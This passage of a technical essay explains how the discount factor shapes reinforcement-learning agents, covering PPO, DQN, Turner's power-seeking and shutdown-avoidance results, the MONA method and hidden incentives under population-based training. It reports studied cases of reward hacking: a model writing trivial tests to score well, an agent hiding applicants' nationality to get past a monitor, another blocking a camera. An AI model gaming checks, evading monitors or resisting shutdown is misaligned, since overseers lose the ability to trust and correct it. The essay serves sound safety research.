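The usual form of PPO also departs from theory. To maximize the discounted return from the start of an episode, an update based on step $t$ should have weight $\gamma^t$, but most implementations leave this factor out. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* gives the intuitive reason: with the factor, late steps would get almost no weight in training, even though the designer cares about the whole episode.

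Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of omitting the factor $\gamma^t$ by reversing the sign of every reward after the step at which $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at γ = 0.95. Rewards after that point hardly affect the discounted return from the start, yet ordinary PPO earned a much lower discounted return than a version with the factor restored in 10 of 12 cases. In the original tasks, the ordinary version had been better in 8 of 12. Ordinary PPO thus weights actions at step 500 as heavily as those at step 5, and values each by the rewards that soon follow it. Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof by Chris Nota and Philip Thomas that this kind of update is not the gradient of any fixed objective, so it is only approximately true that a PPO agent pursues the discounted return.

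The *Taylor Expansions* paper proposes a way to interpolate between the two returns. Starting from values learned at γ, it treats $(\gamma'-\gamma)$ times the value of each later state as an extra reward. The discounted sum of these rewards is the first correction towards the value at a higher discount $\gamma'$, and repeating this step gives further corrections. For example, with a constant reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and $\gamma'$ = 0.999, the first two corrections raise the estimate from 100 to 190 and then 271, while the value at $\gamma'$ is 1,000. Each correction here closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, but the paper reports better performance from algorithms that use such corrections.

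### Learning aid or goal

The argument that the agent pursues the score is that designers usually choose γ by undiscounted results, and that the best γ can change when the goal does not. Judged by the same measure, running time, Double DQN did best with γ = 1 under the plain reward and γ = 0.99 under the shifted one. PPO needed discounting on the robot tasks until Li and colleagues changed the value network. In the robot experiments of Amit and colleagues, the best γ depended on the amount of training data, which would be odd if γ expressed the agent's goal.

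However, every agent in that search trained on a discounted objective, and a trained DQN's greedy policy chooses actions using only its estimates of discounted return. When discounted and undiscounted returns favor different actions, the policy follows the discounted estimates. TimedTSP illustrates a similar effect for PPO. This produces the metric gap, which a γ close enough to 1 closes in tasks that Blackwell's theorem covers.

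The disagreement is partly about whether "pursue" refers to the process that produced the agent or to the choices the agent makes. Describing the agent's goal as the score or as the discounted return predicts similar behaviour on tasks like those used for selection, but different behaviour if the task later changes. Suppose a designer selects γ = 0.99 on a game whose rewards all arrive within 50 steps, then adds a large reward 500 steps away. An agent that pursued the score would go for the new reward once it had learned where it was. A DQN that keeps γ = 0.99 would give that reward a weight of about 0.007 and might never go for it, however accurate its estimates. The discounted return is therefore the better description for predicting a DQN's choices, provided that the network's outputs are accurate enough to rank the actions correctly.

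A trained agent could also pursue neither return. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a possible future in which agents use learned planning to pursue objectives that matched the reward only on their training tasks. That scenario is speculative and concerns much more capable systems. In an ordinary DQN, the closest equivalent is the greedy policy acting on wrong Q-values in unfamiliar states.

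### Long horizons and keeping options open

A designer may want the agent to discount future rewards more heavily than the score does. One reason comes from Turner's theory of optimal policies, in which he proves that, in a range of Markov decision processes, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. He calls this power-seeking, in a formal sense that doesn't require the agent to want power. He also proves results showing that such incentives can carry over from one discount rate to another.

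A small example shows where γ comes in. An agent can enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or move to a hub and from there to any one of three other states, where it then stays forever. Each of the five states has a reward per step drawn at random between 0 and 1. If $s$ is the reward for shutdown, $h$ for the hub and $m$ the largest of the other three, the agent avoids shutdown when

$$h + \frac{\gamma m}{1-\gamma} > \frac{s}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (1-\gamma)h + \gamma m > s$$

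On average $h$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 0.75, so the probability of avoiding shutdown is $0.5 + 0.25\gamma$, which is one half at γ = 0 and approaches three quarters as γ approaches 1. The probability rises with γ because a far-sighted agent gains from having three destinations to choose from, while a short-sighted agent compares one random reward with another.

This calculation, like Turner's theorems about optimal policies, applies to agents that have solved their task exactly and to reward functions drawn from a broad range. Designers do not pick rewards at random, and a trained network is rarely optimal. Turner extends the theory to a wide class of other decision procedures, which weakens the objection about optimality. Neither the calculation nor Turner's work shows that a particular Atari agent avoids being switched off, and most Atari games offer no action for doing so.

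### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A more immediate reason to shorten the horizon is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward that it does not itself earn. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent at γ = 0 and adds an overseer's judgement of each action's future usefulness. In the notation of Q-values,

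$$Q_{\text{ordinary}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr], \qquad Q_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval. The approval takes the place of the bootstrapped term. An agent trained this way can still act with the future in mind, but its foresight comes from what the overseer expects to work.

In one experiment, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a request for a program into test cases and then wrote code for them. The first step earned reward for valid and correct tests, but none for thoroughness. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 1 at that step, and the later code passes trivial tests every time and thorough ones 60% of the time. At γ = 1, the first action is worth 2 with trivial tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. At γ = 0, both are worth 1, so a little approval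 for thoroughness makes thorough tests the better choice.

The experiment mostly matched this arithmetic. Over ten runs, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned high measured rewards by writing tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned lower measured rewards but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues report the same contrast in two other settings. In a loan-review task, the ordinary agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes to get past a monitor. In a grid world, it blocked a camera to score twice. The researchers also found that noisy approval could work well, and that multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on the outcomes of the agent's actions.

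The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that fit within one step, and the designer decides what counts as a step when dividing up the task. Setting γ = 0 also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and a model could have learned long-range behaviour before MONA training began.

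The main drawback of MONA is lower performance, because an overseer cannot approve a plan whose merit they cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Rewarding a strategy nobody understands is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, such a strategy could be a discovery or a reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider today's risks too limited to justify the lost performance, so they do not recommend training current systems with MONA.

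### When selection restores the long horizon

A low γ removes long-range incentives from the learning update, but other parts of the training process may still respond to them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present when a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner would not learn to act on it even with ample capacity and experience. Setting γ = 0 is meant to hide the incentive to change the world for later gain.

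Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move. Suppose defecting adds 1 to the present reward and subtracts 2 from the next one. An agent that always defects earns −1 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Defecting changes the discounted return by 1 − 2γ, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect every time, and it passes the test if it does.

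Plain learning algorithms passed the test, but many failed badly when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes every learner's settings. Each learner's own updates still favour defection, but learners that happen to cooperate collect more reward between comparisons, so their weights get copied. This outer selection loop has a horizon as long as the interval, whatever γ the inner updates use.

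Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed sometimes, even without an outer loop. In the version with these payoffs, one way it can fail is that the agent's behaviour changes while it cannot see its previous move. When it mostly defects, its estimate for defecting falls towards −1, while its estimate for cooperating, updated only by occasional exploration, may still be near 0. The agent then switches to cooperating. Defecting would now earn 1, but the agent rarely tries it, so that estimate recovers slowly. The data can therefore make cooperating look better in the present round, although defecting always earns more in that round.

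Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns in time to benefit from its own earlier move. With this change, all the methods that had failed the tests passed them.

It did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where a system can raise its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by changing which users stay and what they like. Population-based training produced earlier and larger shifts in users' interests, and larger changes to the user base for the same accuracy. The simulation assumes some change of this kind, so it shows that an outer loop can strengthen the effect but does not estimate its size in real recommendation systems.

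A designer who picks γ by undiscounted score also runs an outer loop, but trying five values of γ once applies only weak selection. Saving hundreds of policies and keeping the one with the best running time, as in the algorithm-tuning study, selects among weights directly, and population-based training does so repeatedly during a single run. The more often such selection happens, the more the surviving agents' behaviour can reflect the long-run score rather than the training γ. This helps when the score measures what the designer wants. It would undermine a method like MONA if a developer trained many agents and kept copying those with the highest measured returns, because selection would favour the multi-step hacks that each agent's own updates do not reinforce.
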